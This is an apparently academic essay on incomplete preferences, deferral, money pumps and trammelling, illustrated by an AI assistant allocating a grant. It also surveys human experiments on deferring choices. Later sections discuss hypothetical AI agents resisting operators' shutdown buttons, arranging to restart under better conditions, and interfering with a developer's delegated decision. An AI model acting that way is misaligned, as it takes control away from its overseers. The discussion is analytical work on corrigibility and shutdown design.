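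They distinguish two forms of this aversion, which lead to different responses to the donor's offer to improve the clinic when the menu already contains the original clinic and the school. An agent with an intrinsic aversion dislikes any incomparable pair on its menu, so it would rather not add the improved clinic, which is incomparable with the school. An agent with an instrumental aversion dislikes incomparability only among options that nothing else on the menu beats. It welcomes the improved clinic because it beats the original. Arlegi and colleagues place a 2012 model by Danan and co-authors, suitably reformulated, in the instrumental family. They also construct a model in which the aversion coexists with a preference for flexibility, in contrast to an impossibility result by Pejsachowicz and Toussaert.

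Other models explain deferral without assuming that the agent expects to learn more. In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, an agent pays to leave a decision to someone else, to its later self or to nature because it lacks confidence in the relevant beliefs. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou 2026) treats deferral as an extra option that grows more attractive as the choice gets harder. In one version of the model, a person facing two equally attractive options puts off the choice half the time, whether or not anything will happen in the meantime. These models may describe people well, but they assume more than incomplete preferences, such as a taste for confidence or a response to difficulty. A developer who wants an AI agent to wait would have to build in that extra feature.

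### How much waiting can cost

Return to the case in which the standards are rival hypotheses, and suppose that a survey will reveal the right one at a cost of c points. Waiting then scores (10 − c, 10 − c). If the survey is free, waiting beats both projects by unanimity. At any positive cost, however small, the clinic scores higher than waiting on the health standard and the school scores higher on the education standard, so waiting no longer beats either. Nor does either project beat waiting until c reaches 8. Between these points the assistant may wait, but its preferences do not require it to. (If it can also return the grant for a score of (5, 5), that option beats waiting once c exceeds 5. The rest of this calculation leaves it out.)

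In this comparison, one option beats another only if it does so under both standards, which amounts to letting the probability of each standard run from 0 to 1. Most agents would have a narrower range. If the probability of the health standard runs from r to 1 − r, with r at most 1/2, each project is worth between 2 + 8r and 10 − 8r, while waiting is always worth 10 − c. Waiting therefore beats both projects if c is below 8r, and both projects beat waiting if c is above 8 − 8r. Under maximality, this gives the following limits.

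| Probability of the health standard | The assistant must wait | It may do either | It must not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | c below 4 | c = 4 | c above 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | c below 3.2 | c from 3.2 to 4.8 | c above 4.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | c below 0.8 | c from 0.8 to 7.2 | c above 7.2 |
| 0 to 1 | Only if c = 0 | c between 0 and 8 | c of 8 or more |

An assistant with a wider range of probabilities is more undecided between the projects, but it has to wait at fewer survey costs, because the unanimity rule requires waiting only if every probability in the range favours it. At p = 0.9 the clinic is already a good bet and the survey is worth only 0.8 points, so any assistant whose range includes 0.9 is free to skip a survey that costs more than that. An assistant with definite even odds has complete preferences and will wait for the survey even at a cost of almost 4 points. A developer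 who wants the assistant to wait is therefore better served by doubt with a definite probability than by a wide gap in the assistant's preferences.

With probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, worst-case choice requires the assistant to wait at any cost below 7.2, because each project has a worst case of 2.8. E-admissibility forbids waiting at any cost above 4, because at every probability one of the projects is worth at least 6. A worst-case chooser is therefore the most willing to wait for a survey that is certain to show which project is better.

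A survey may also fail to settle the matter. If the assistant's range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the survey is right 80 per cent of the time, a result favouring health moves the range to between 0.73 and 0.86, where the clinic is clearly better. A result favouring education makes the school clearly better. Following the survey scores 8.4 on average whichever standard is right, so the assistant must wait if the cost is below 1.6. If its range is 0.1 to 0.9, a result favouring health moves it only to between 0.31 and 0.97. After either result the assistant still cannot rank the two projects, so it is permitted to fund the one that the survey counts against. Waiting is then permissible but not required, even if the survey is free, because the assistant cannot expect to be able to rank the options in time, which is the expectation that Arlegi and colleagues describe.

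If both standards are right, a survey has nothing to reveal about which to follow. Suppose the assistant waits anyway, and the developer eventually picks the clinic with probability q and the school otherwise. Waiting then has expected scores of (2 + 8q, 10 − 8q). Unless q is 0 or 1, this is incomparable with each project, as handing over at (6, 6) was, so the assistant never has to wait, even if the delay doesn't lower the scores. If the delay lowers both scores by c, one of the projects is better than waiting once c reaches the smaller of 8q and 8(1 − q), which is 4 if the developer is equally likely to pick either.

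### When information widens the range

Either result of the 80 per cent survey narrows the assistant's range of probabilities. Information can also widen the range, whatever the result, which statisticians call dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) examines when this happens, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that it conflicts with Good's result.

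This can happen with just two coins. Coin X is fair. Coin Y is independent of X, and its probability of landing heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent can take a bet that wins 0.6 if X lands heads and loses 0.4 if it lands tails. Because X is fair, the bet has an expected value of 0.1.

Before deciding, the agent can learn whether the two coins landed the same way without giving anything up. The probability that both land heads is θ/2, and the probability that both land tails is (1 − θ)/2, so the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever θ is. If they match, the probability that X landed heads is (θ/2)/(1/2) = θ. If they do not, it is 1 − θ. Since θ could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer changes the agent's probability that X landed heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent has no idea which way Y is biased. If it knew, the answer would be good evidence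 about X.

After either answer, the bet could be worth anything from −0.4 to 0.6. An agent that chooses by the worst case turns it down and gets nothing. If the agent foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer.

The same thing can happen with advice. Suppose the school is no longer an option, so the assistant must either fund the clinic or return the grant, and it gives the two standards definite even odds. The clinic is worth 6 and returning the grant 5, so it would fund the clinic. Now a consultant offers to say which standard is right, but the assistant has no idea whether she is always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. Whatever she says, the assistant's probability for the health standard widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the worst case for the clinic falls to 2. An assistant that goes by the worst case would then return the grant, so it would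 give up as much as a point to avoid hearing her. It would have the same reason not to ask the developer for advice if it knew as little about her reliability. Neth concludes more generally that AI agents with imprecise probabilities may not always want to learn what people prefer, which matters for models in which an AI defers to a human to learn.

One response is to hear the information and ignore it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) argues that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict. In the example, an agent that could bind itself to take the bet whatever it heard would lose nothing by listening. But a worst-case chooser no longer wants the bet once it has heard the answer, so it needs some way to hold itself to its earlier plan.

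### Which rules require ignorance

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined cases in which agents with sets of probabilities pay to avoid free information. Bradley and Steele say their findings about the main choice rules are similar, and they add a general proof. They assume that the agent cannot commit itself now to a later choice. Instead, it predicts what it will choose and treats that as a fact about the world.

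They compare such an agent to a committee in which each member has definite probabilities. By Good's theorem, every member would want the free information if she alone were to make the later choice. But the committee makes that choice, so the members may not all want the information, because some may think the committee will misuse it.

Bradley and Steele say that one option beats another only if, for every member, its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. In the coin case, one member is sure that Y lands heads. In her view, the agent should take the bet if the coins match, when it is worth 0.6, and refuse it if they don't, when it is worth −0.4. But maximality permits the agent to take or refuse the bet after either answer. She values learning at 0.3 if the agent bets only when the coins match, 0.1 if it always bets, 0 if it never bets, and −0.2 if it bets only when they don't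 match. Not learning is worth 0.1 to her, which is between −0.2 and 0.3. So neither learning nor not learning beats the other, and maximality permits both.

They prove that maximality always permits an agent to take free information. After any piece of news, the agent may choose the action that a given member considers best, since the members cannot unanimously prefer another action to it. The agent could therefore follow that member's judgement throughout. By Good's theorem, the member thinks that doing so is at least as good as choosing without the information. So no member can hold that remaining ignorant is better no matter how the agent acts later, and maximality would rule out learning only if every member held this. Bradley and Steele find that E-admissibility also always permits an agent to take free information, whereas worst-case choice can require an agent to pay to avoid it.

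Worst-case choice causes trouble because it completes the ranking in a way that violates independence, as the earlier coin toss between the clinic and the school showed. An agent violates independence if, for example, it prefers A to B but prefers "B if it rains, otherwise C" to "A if it rains, otherwise C". If this agent first learns whether it will rain, it will choose A when rain is coming, and so end up with the gamble it likes less. It would therefore rather choose before it knows. Bradley and Steele argue that a theory of choice for imprecise beliefs has to give up either independence or completeness, and that it is better to give up completeness, because an agent that does so is permitted to avoid free information but never required to.

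They consider this the best result available because they think any plausible rule for imprecise probabilities will sometimes permit an agent to pay for ignorance. They therefore replace the principle that paying for ignorance is always irrational with the weaker principle that it should never be the only permissible choice. But their test permits payments larger than the value of the bet. In the coin example, it allows the agent to pay almost 0.3 to avoid an answer that bears on a bet worth 0.1. In their own example, which uses urns, it allows a payment of almost 1.5 to protect a bet worth 1. The payments can be this large because the agent treats its later choice as something it cannot influence, so it has to allow for the possibility that it will bet on exactly the wrong occasions. A defender of completeness could reasonably reply that an agent this unsure of its own conduct needs a plan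 for its later choices more than a weaker principle.

Maximality likewise permits the assistant either to listen to the consultant or to refuse. If the consultant is always right, hearing her is worth from 3.5 to 7.5, depending on what the assistant does with the advice, while funding the clinic at once is worth 6. The rule doesn't determine whether the assistant will listen.

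## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences can keep its options open over a series of choices

An agent that applies maximality to one choice at a time can end up with less than it started with. Suppose the assistant has assigned the grant to the clinic, A = (10, 2), and can move it to the school, B = (2, 10). If it does, it can then move the grant again, to a smaller clinic, A− = (9, 1). Maximality permits both moves, because the assistant cannot rank either clinic against the school. If it makes both, it ends up one point worse on each standard than if it had left the grant with the first clinic.

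This is a dynamic choice problem in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in which each choice in a series seems to serve the agent's concerns but the series as a whole does not. Philosophers call this kind of series a money pump, because a trader could use it to extract money from the agent. Money pumps are the main argument that rationality requires complete preferences. AI safety researchers have also used them to predict that a capable agent will learn to avoid such losses, and that its preferences will become complete in the process.

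### Allowed to lose, or forced to

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) attributes the pump with a single worsened option to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997. This pump allows the assistant to lose but does not force it to. An assistant that tosses a fair coin whenever either choice is permissible keeps the clinic half the time, ends with the school a quarter of the time and ends with the smaller clinic a quarter of the time. A trader could not rely on the pump, since an assistant that stops at the school has only exchanged one project for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing, whereas in a forcing pump rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step.

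The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that an agent with a gap in its preferences must be permitted to make the first swap. Gustafsson replies that this assumes the agent doesn't look ahead. An assistant that foresees the offer of the smaller clinic might have a reason to stay with the original one.

He then argues that the assistant must stay with the original clinic. Making both swaps would leave it worse off with nothing gained, which is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The swap to the smaller clinic is not, because by then the original clinic is no longer available and the assistant does not prefer the school to the smaller clinic. The swap to the school must therefore be the mistake. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so that swap is a mistake even if the assistant would have stopped at the school. The resulting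 principle is roughly that an agent should take an option now if giving it up might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything it prefers.

This principle of precaution protects the assistant from Chang's pump, but it also makes Gustafsson's own pump work. In that pump, the assistant starts with the clinic and faces at most four choices, which it knows about in advance.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
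|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle for a smaller clinic, (9, 1) | Go on to choice 2 |
| 2 | Settle for a still smaller clinic, (8, 0) | Go on to choice 3 |
| 3 | Settle for the school, (2, 10) | Go on to choice 4 |
| 4 | Settle for a smaller school, (1, 9) | Keep the original clinic, (10, 2) |

The assistant reasons backwards. At choice 4 it might choose either the smaller school or the clinic, because it cannot rank them. Going on from choice 3 therefore risks the smaller school and offers nothing it prefers to the school, so precaution requires it to take the school. Choice 2 is then in effect between (8, 0) and the school, and the assistant might choose either. Going on from choice 1 therefore risks (8, 0) and offers nothing it prefers to (9, 1), so it must settle for (9, 1), even though it could have kept the original clinic by going on each time. If small payments don't change the preferences,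 the trader can extend the scheme backwards until the assistant pays a large sum.

This pump does force a loss, but it needs many premises. One is that if two options stay unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also stay unranked when the other is made slightly worse. The grant example satisfies this. The most important premise is what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which what it is rational to choose can depend only on the options still ahead of the agent. Without it, the assistant can go on three times and then keep the clinic, refusing the smaller school because it has already passed up a better school.

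### Refusing what is worse than a forgone option

In Chang's pump, an assistant that keeps a record of what it has given up can move to the school and then stop, because it could have had a better clinic than the one now on offer. Brian Weatherson's Caprice rule has this effect. In the form AI safety researchers usually debate, it forbids an agent from choosing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

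The two swaps also fail a stricter test, which requires a single weighting to support both. Each swap is supported by some weighting, but with weight w on health, moving from the clinic to the school makes sense only if w is at most 1/2, and moving from the school to the smaller clinic only if w is at least 9/16. Gustafsson reports a similar example by Wlodek Rabinowicz, who used it to argue that a series of choices can be irrational even though no choice in it is.

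Gustafsson objects that the forgone clinic is a sunk cost once the assistant holds the school. The assistant can no longer fund that clinic, so he sees no reason for it to count against the smaller clinic. He adds that if each choice in a series is rational when the agent makes it, the irrationality of the whole series never guides the agent.

These objections have some force as claims about what rationality requires of a person guided only by her preferences, but less against a developer designing an agent. The Caprice rule never requires the assistant to take something it likes less. It only settles choices that the assistant's preferences leave open, and something has to settle them. But the rule depends on memory, so if the assistant lost its records after moving to the school, it would again be free to take the smaller clinic.

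The assistant can also avoid this by comparing whole plans at the start: keep the clinic, move to the school and stop, or move to the school and then to the smaller clinic. Keeping the clinic is better than the last plan on both standards, so the assistant should adopt one of the other two. But if it reconsiders after reaching the school and looks only at the options still available, maximality again permits the smaller clinic. To rule that out, it has to stick to its plan or take its earlier options into account.

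### Petersen's rule and theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) combines planning with a record of earlier options. A revised treatment, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, according to Petersen's list of publications.

He starts from strong maximality, a rule from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The rule removes every option that the agent likes less than some other option, and then any option that the agent regards as exactly as good as one already removed. For an agent with transitive preferences, like the assistant, this is the same as maximality. The two rules can differ for agents that satisfy only Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that forbids cycles of weak preference containing a strict preference.

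Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, permits a plan at a given moment if and only if the plan is strongly maximal among those still available and no acceptable plan available earlier was better. In Chang's pump, an assistant following this rule may keep the clinic or stop at the school, but may not take the smaller clinic. In Gustafsson's pump, it may likewise end only with the clinic or the school.

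Petersen proves that this holds generally. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either. An opportunistic agent therefore never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. All the results below assume Suzumura consistency and a finite number of plans.

| How the agent chooses | What it faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong maximality, one step at a time | No chance events | It is unexploitable, though it may still lose in a non-forcing pump |
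| Dynamic strong maximality, planning afresh at each step | No chance events | It can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others |
| Dynamic strong maximality, planning afresh at each step | Chance events whose probabilities do not depend on its later plans | A plan is acceptable now exactly when the rest of it is acceptable later |
| Dynamic strong maximality, predicting its own later choices | Chance events of any kind | The same, even if the probabilities depend on its later plans |

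The results with chance events also assume that the agent values a plan by averaging over what the plan would do in each contingency, and that its preferences between ways of continuing do not change as events unfold. An agent that predicts its own later choices also needs a way to handle ties. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz that solves the problem once for each way the tie might go, then compares the solutions. He shows that strong maximality with this procedure does not always prevent losses, but dynamic strong maximality does. The result follows immediately for an agent that sticks to its original plan, because such an agent never adopts a dominated plan.

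Petersen also uses definite probabilities throughout, so his agents have incomplete preferences but not imprecise beliefs. The theorems therefore do not cover an assistant whose range of probabilities widens when it consults an adviser of unknown reliability.

### Whether any theorem requires completeness

AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue strategies that are worse than others available to it. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies its axioms, but not that an agent violating them will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that such an agent will lose something, but they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, so their conclusions are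 not theorems. The argument for completeness, for instance, assumes that the options an agent has turned down will not affect what it does next.

Thornley also notes that philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety researchers usually predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Even if rationality required Decision-Tree Separability, these researchers would need a further reason to think that training produces agents that obey it. Petersen's theorems also weaken their prediction, since the theorems describe agents that avoid loss and still have gaps in their preferences.

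A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond seems to contradict Petersen. Hammond proves that an agent's behaviour in decision trees can be explained as avoiding regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances only if its underlying comparisons are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom. The apparent conflict arises because the two count different things as an explanation. Hammond requires comparisons between outcomes to account for behaviour in every tree. An assistant that may take the smaller clinic when the only alternative is the school, but must refuse it after giving up the original clinic, treats the same pair of outcomes differently in different trees. If its history is allowed to affect its choices in this way, the assistant can avoid loss without a complete ranking.

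So the dispute is about whether an agent's past options may affect its choices. Thornley is right that mathematics does not settle this. The danger of losing out therefore does not rule out incomplete preferences, though they may not last in a trained agent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales concludes more generally from the debate that researchers should use several models of advanced AI, and that working out what goals such a system would have sometimes matters more than formalising how it decides.

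### The committee whose members trade

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, give a different reason to expect the gaps to close. Their example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They call this pattern strong incompleteness and show that no single utility function fits it. The assistant's preferences have the same pattern, with the school in place of anchovy.

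One can picture the assistant as a committee in which a health member and an education member can each veto any change. The objection is that the members can do better by making deals.

Suppose the assistant will face one of two equally likely situations. In one it holds the school and can switch to the improved clinic, (11, 3). In the other it holds the clinic and can switch to an improved school, (3, 11). If the members decide case by case, the education member vetoes the switch to the clinic and the health member vetoes the switch to the school, so the assistant never switches and its expected scores are (6, 6). If the members agree beforehand to allow both switches, the expected scores rise to (7, 7). But an assistant that follows this agreement acts as if it preferred the improved clinic to the school and the improved school to the clinic, just as an agent that simply added the two scores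 would.

Petersen replies that his results do not depend on committees, because a single agent with gaps in its preferences is not a group of agents with complete preferences. He accepts that collusion would be a serious obstacle to building such an agent out of smaller ones. He also points out that under his rule there is nothing to gain from a deal, because no available plan beats the one the agent follows.

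That is true, but partly because the rule already includes the gains from the deal. Measured in advance, the assistant's four plans score as follows.

| Plan | Expected scores | Weights on health that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | (6, 6) | None |
| Switch only to the improved clinic | (10.5, 2.5) | 9/16 or more |
| Switch only to the improved school | (2.5, 10.5) | 7/16 or less |
| Switch in both situations | (7, 7) | From 7/16 to 9/16 |

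Dynamic strong maximality rules out the plan "never switch" and permits the other three. Whichever of these the assistant follows, it will act exactly like an agent with a fixed weighting of the two standards. More generally, if an agent can randomise between plans, every undominated plan in a finite problem is best under some weighting. So Wentworth and Lorell are right about the behaviour each plan produces. But the assistant's preferences don't determine which of the three plans it will follow, whereas an agent with a complete ranking would be free to choose among them only if it were indifferent.

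### How trammelling happens

Trammelling is the worry that an agent with incomplete preferences will come to act as if they were complete. The worry arises from the rule that protects the assistant from the money pump.

If someone offered the assistant only the school and the smaller clinic, it could take either. But once it has given up the original clinic for the school, it must refuse the smaller clinic every time it is offered, and an observer would conclude that it prefers the school. If it later exchanges the school for returning the grant, at (5, 5), it must also refuse a smaller school at (1, 9), which it could otherwise have taken. Each option it passes up rules out everything worse than that option, so it can accept fewer unranked alternatives as the series gets longer.

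Petersen argues that if the assistant knows its future choices in advance, this is not trammelling. He defines trammelling as repeated choice shrinking the set of options that the rule permits. At the start, the rule permitted the clinic and the school, and ruled out the smaller clinic because the original clinic was better, so refusing the smaller clinic later does not shrink that set. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. He extends the argument to chance events, because a plan already specifies what to do in each contingency. This part, written with Eric Chen, is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

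The argument does not work if the agent fails to foresee that it will have further choices. Suppose the assistant thinks that its decision between the clinic and the school is final, picks the school, and only then learns that it could move to the smaller clinic. It never had a plan for this choice. Petersen extends his rule so that the agent also avoids anything worse than an option it knew it could have had earlier, which means that it must keep the school. He accepts that this is trammelling and proves limits on it, assuming there are no chance events:

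- If the newly discovered choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs.
- If they lead to new outcomes and the agent's preferences are transitive, its choice stays open whenever the available outcomes are all incomparable with one another and nothing beats any of them.
- If the outcomes also divide into classes, with every pair comparable inside a class and no pair comparable across classes, the number of outcomes among which choice stays open is at least the number of classes.

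In the grant example, one class could contain the clinics of different sizes and another the schools. However many offers the assistant receives, the best clinic and the best school remain unranked against each other, and only worse versions drop out. But the last result requires comparability to be transitive, and adding one failed project scoring (1, 1) breaks this condition. That project is comparable with both the clinic and the school, which are not comparable with each other, so the outcomes no longer divide into classes. The condition fits the shutdown proposal better, since its agent ranks courses of events of the same length but never those of different lengths.

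### Permitted plans or later behaviour

In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this account only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks one of several permitted plans and from then on behaves as if it had the complete preferences that go with that plan. This behaviour matters to anyone who wants to switch the agent off, because if the agent happens to pick a plan on which nobody presses its shutdown button, it may prevent its operators from pressing it, even though it could have picked a different plan.

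Petersen answered that the set of permitted plans shows what the agent does not mind. If the rule permitted only plans on which the agent keeps running, the agent would have a reason to shift probability towards those plans. The shutdown proposal needs an agent with no such reason, and gaps in the agent's preferences help to meet that need. He agreed that permitting several plans does not by itself make an agent safe to switch off, and said that Thornley's further conditions on how the agent chooses are meant to supply what is missing. He had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it satisfied both those conditions and his own rule.

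He also used a version of the small-improvement argument to deny that one can treat the agent as having complete preferences even after it has chosen. An agent that was indifferent between the improved clinic and the school would always take an improved school over both, but the assistant might still take the improved clinic.

This is a good argument for modelling the agent with incomplete preferences to predict how it will choose in new problems. It doesn't address Wentworth's concern that, in the problem it is already in, the agent may follow a plan to the end and resist interruption. Wentworth later stated his test in terms of behaviour. At various times the agent can spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, and it should decline every time.

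Another participant in the discussion described a harder case for Petersen's rule. Suppose the assistant holds the original clinic and can reach the improved clinic only by first moving to the school. The rule then forbids it to stay where it is, because a plan that leads to the improved clinic is better. It may stop at the school or go on to the improved clinic, but either way it must move to the school, which it could refuse to do if the school were the only offer. Avoiding missed gains can therefore require an agent to move between options it cannot rank. In the shutdown version, an agent might let its operators switch it off after arranging to restart under better conditions.

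### Whether a deferred choice survives

In the earlier case where both standards are right, the assistant has handed the choice to its developer, for a score of (5.5, 5.5) after a delay that takes off half a point. Before she decides, the assistant gets a chance to take the decision back and fund the clinic itself, which now scores (9.5, 1.5). Maximality applied to this choice alone would permit that. Dynamic strong maximality forbids it, because the assistant could have funded the clinic at the start for (10, 2). It forbids taking the decision back to fund the school for the same reason, so the assistant must leave the decision with the developer.

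Here the record of forgone options keeps the assistant from reversing its deferral only because the delay lowers the clinic's scores. If the delay didn't lower them, reversing the deferral would give the assistant exactly the clinic it could have had at the start, and the rule would permit this. The rule would also permit a reversal if an unforeseen donation raised the clinic's scores by a point, since the clinic would then be worth (10.5, 2.5) after the delay.

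An agent might also value keeping its choices open. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, study an agent that can only partially rank its future decisions but wants its choices to be consistent over time. In their theory, the link between its plans and its later choices forces it to have a "utility for flexibility". Petersen's rule requires consistency but gives open options no value of their own, so the assistant may close them as long as it doesn't end up with something worse than it could have had.

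The committee's deal threatens the deferral more directly. Suppose that nothing is lost by delay, and that the assistant can see which project the developer is about to fund and can divert the money from the school to the improved clinic, or from the clinic to the improved school. These are the two situations from before, so never interfering scores (6, 6) and interfering in both scores (7, 7). Under dynamic strong maximality, the assistant therefore may not leave her decision alone. Wentworth suggested that an agent with a shutdown button might similarly sometimes cause its operators to press it and sometimes stop them, depending on which did more good by the agent's own standards.

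If each interference carried a penalty of more than one point, the rule would no longer require the assistant to interfere, because interfering both times would score below (6, 6). But the rule would still permit the assistant to interfere in one direction only. With a two-point penalty, diverting money from the school to the improved clinic, and otherwise leaving the developer alone, scores (9.5, 1.5) on average. This is incomparable with (6, 6), and the two options stay incomparable until the penalty reaches nine points.

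## Experiments on people who may put off a choice

Most experiments on whether decision makers leave a choice open when they cannot rank the options have been on people. A single forced choice cannot show that a person has no ranking, so Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, lets people postpone. He assumes that a person cannot rank two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either option now.

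Danan tested this with Anthony Ziegelmeyer in two sessions held a week apart. In the first session, subjects compared a sure gain with a lottery that had two equally likely prizes. They could commit to one option at once or leave the choice until the second session. Committing earned a small bonus, so subjects who didn't mind when they chose had a reason to commit. In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Their measure of indecision was about the same for riskier and safer lotteries.

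The conclusion depends on Danan's assumption, which can fail in two ways. If both standards are right, the assistant cannot rank waiting against either project, so it may commit at once, and its choice will not reveal that its preferences are incomplete. And a person with complete preferences will pay to wait if she expects to learn something useful during the week, as Good's theorem implies.

### Choosing headsets with and without the option to defer

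*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could defer with people who could not. Subjects at the University of St Andrews saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in brand and features. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset.

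In the first experiment, winners who had deferred at the drawn menu lost £1 of a £7 allowance, and subjects could try the headsets before the final choice. In the second, deferring cost 50p of an £8 allowance and gave subjects no new information. The analysis covers 128 people who had to choose and 154 who could defer. Of the 154, 35 per cent deferred at least once, and this group deferred at almost half of the menus.

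People who could defer were more consistent in the choices they made. A person was inconsistent if, for example, they picked one headset over another from one menu and reversed this in the next. Of those who could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. The difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are pooled.

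Part of this difference is mechanical, because people who often defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of people who would have looked consistent if they had picked at random from the menus where they actually chose. The correction hardly changes the figure for forced choice, since random answers to all 26 menus are almost never consistent. It lowers the figure to 61 per cent for people who could defer, leaving a gap of only 4 percentage points.

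A personality questionnaire that measured decisiveness gives better evidence that forcing a choice does some harm to consistency. Among the most decisive third of subjects, the option to defer made almost no difference. Among the least decisive third, 47 per cent of those who had to choose were consistent, compared with 78 per cent of those who could defer. The harm may fade with practice. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignore each subject's first five decisions, the uncorrected overall gap between those who had to choose and those who could defer falls from 14 points to 8.

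In a third experiment, however, in which people chose between pairs of lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no overall difference in consistency between the two groups. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) counts three studies that found free choices to be significantly more consistent than forced ones. One of the three, Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), also let subjects select several items from a menu, so they could express indifference. Stable preferences that allow for indifference, incompleteness or both explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of its subjects well.

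### Lotteries that people saw five times

Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment shows which choices people put off, but not what forcing a choice does, because all 308 subjects in Britain and Germany could defer. Subjects saw 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and learned nothing new between rounds. If the experimenters drew a menu at which a subject had deferred, she then had to choose a lottery from it and pay a fee of 0.50 pounds or euros.

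Subjects deferred in about 2 per cent of all decisions, much less often than with the headsets. The share who deferred at least once stayed at 15 or 16 per cent in each round, even though people otherwise became more consistent. In the first round, 34 per cent behaved as if they were maximising a utility function with no ties, compared with 57.5 per cent in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou take the steady rate of deferral as possible evidence of what Sen called assertive incompleteness, where there is no ranking to find.

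But the pattern of deferrals suggests another reason. Two-fifths of them came from a single menu with these two lotteries:

- a 15 per cent chance of 10 and a 22.5 per cent chance of 20, otherwise nothing
- a 20 per cent chance of 9 and a 17.5 per cent chance of 24, otherwise nothing

Another menu offered the same prizes with every chance of winning doubled. Under the independence axiom, anyone who cannot rank one pair cannot rank the other, so if incomparability were the only reason to defer, both menus should produce the same number of deferrals. Subjects deferred 192 times at the original menu and 59 times at the one with doubled chances. The original pair has more awkward probabilities and is worth half as much, and Dohmen and Gerasimou accept that people may have deferred to avoid the effort of comparing the options. Deferring once cost less than a penny on average, because only one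 decision in 75 was drawn for payment.

### Telling the explanations apart

People might also defer because nothing on offer is good enough, because there are too many options, or because they hope to learn more. In 2018, Gerasimou published separate models of deferral from indecision, undesirable options and overload. In the indecision model, a person chooses only if she prefers one option on the menu to all the others. In the other two models, she has a complete ranking but chooses only if the best option is above some threshold (undesirable options) or the menu is simple enough (overload).

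The models make different predictions about what happens when the menu changes. Suppose that someone defers when offered the clinic and the school.

| Reason for deferring | Offered only the clinic | Offered both projects and a third that is better than either |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot compare them | Chooses | Chooses |
| Neither is good enough | Defers | Chooses if the third is good enough |
| There are too many options | May choose | Defers |
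| She expects to learn which is better | Chooses | Chooses if the third is sure to stay better |

Some of the evidence fits the first row. Gerasimou cites a study in which doctors would prescribe a drug when it was the only one available, but some prescribed nothing when there were two. Both drugs were evidently good enough. Overload doesn't explain the headset data well, because people were no more likely to defer when the menu was larger. In the lottery experiment, people deferred more often when a menu had four lotteries and no clear winner than when it had one lottery that was better than almost everything else, although the difference is only marginally significant.

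The model of indecision also fits 81 per cent of the people who deferred in the headset experiments better than a complete ranking does. This is a weak test, because someone with a complete ranking should never defer, so every deferral counts against that model. The model of indecision is also so permissive that it perfectly fits a person who defers at every menu, by treating her as having no preferences at all, and eight subjects deferred at all 26 menus or all but one or two. In the first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues also had to exclude 58 people who deferred when offered just one headset, which incomparability cannot explain.

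The table's predictions are almost the same whether people defer because they cannot compare the options or because they hope to learn more, so telling these explanations apart requires an experiment in which waiting brings no information. In the second headset experiment, waiting brought none, and people deferred about as often as in the first. But deferring cost half as much as in the first experiment, which may have encouraged people to defer and hidden the effect of removing the information.

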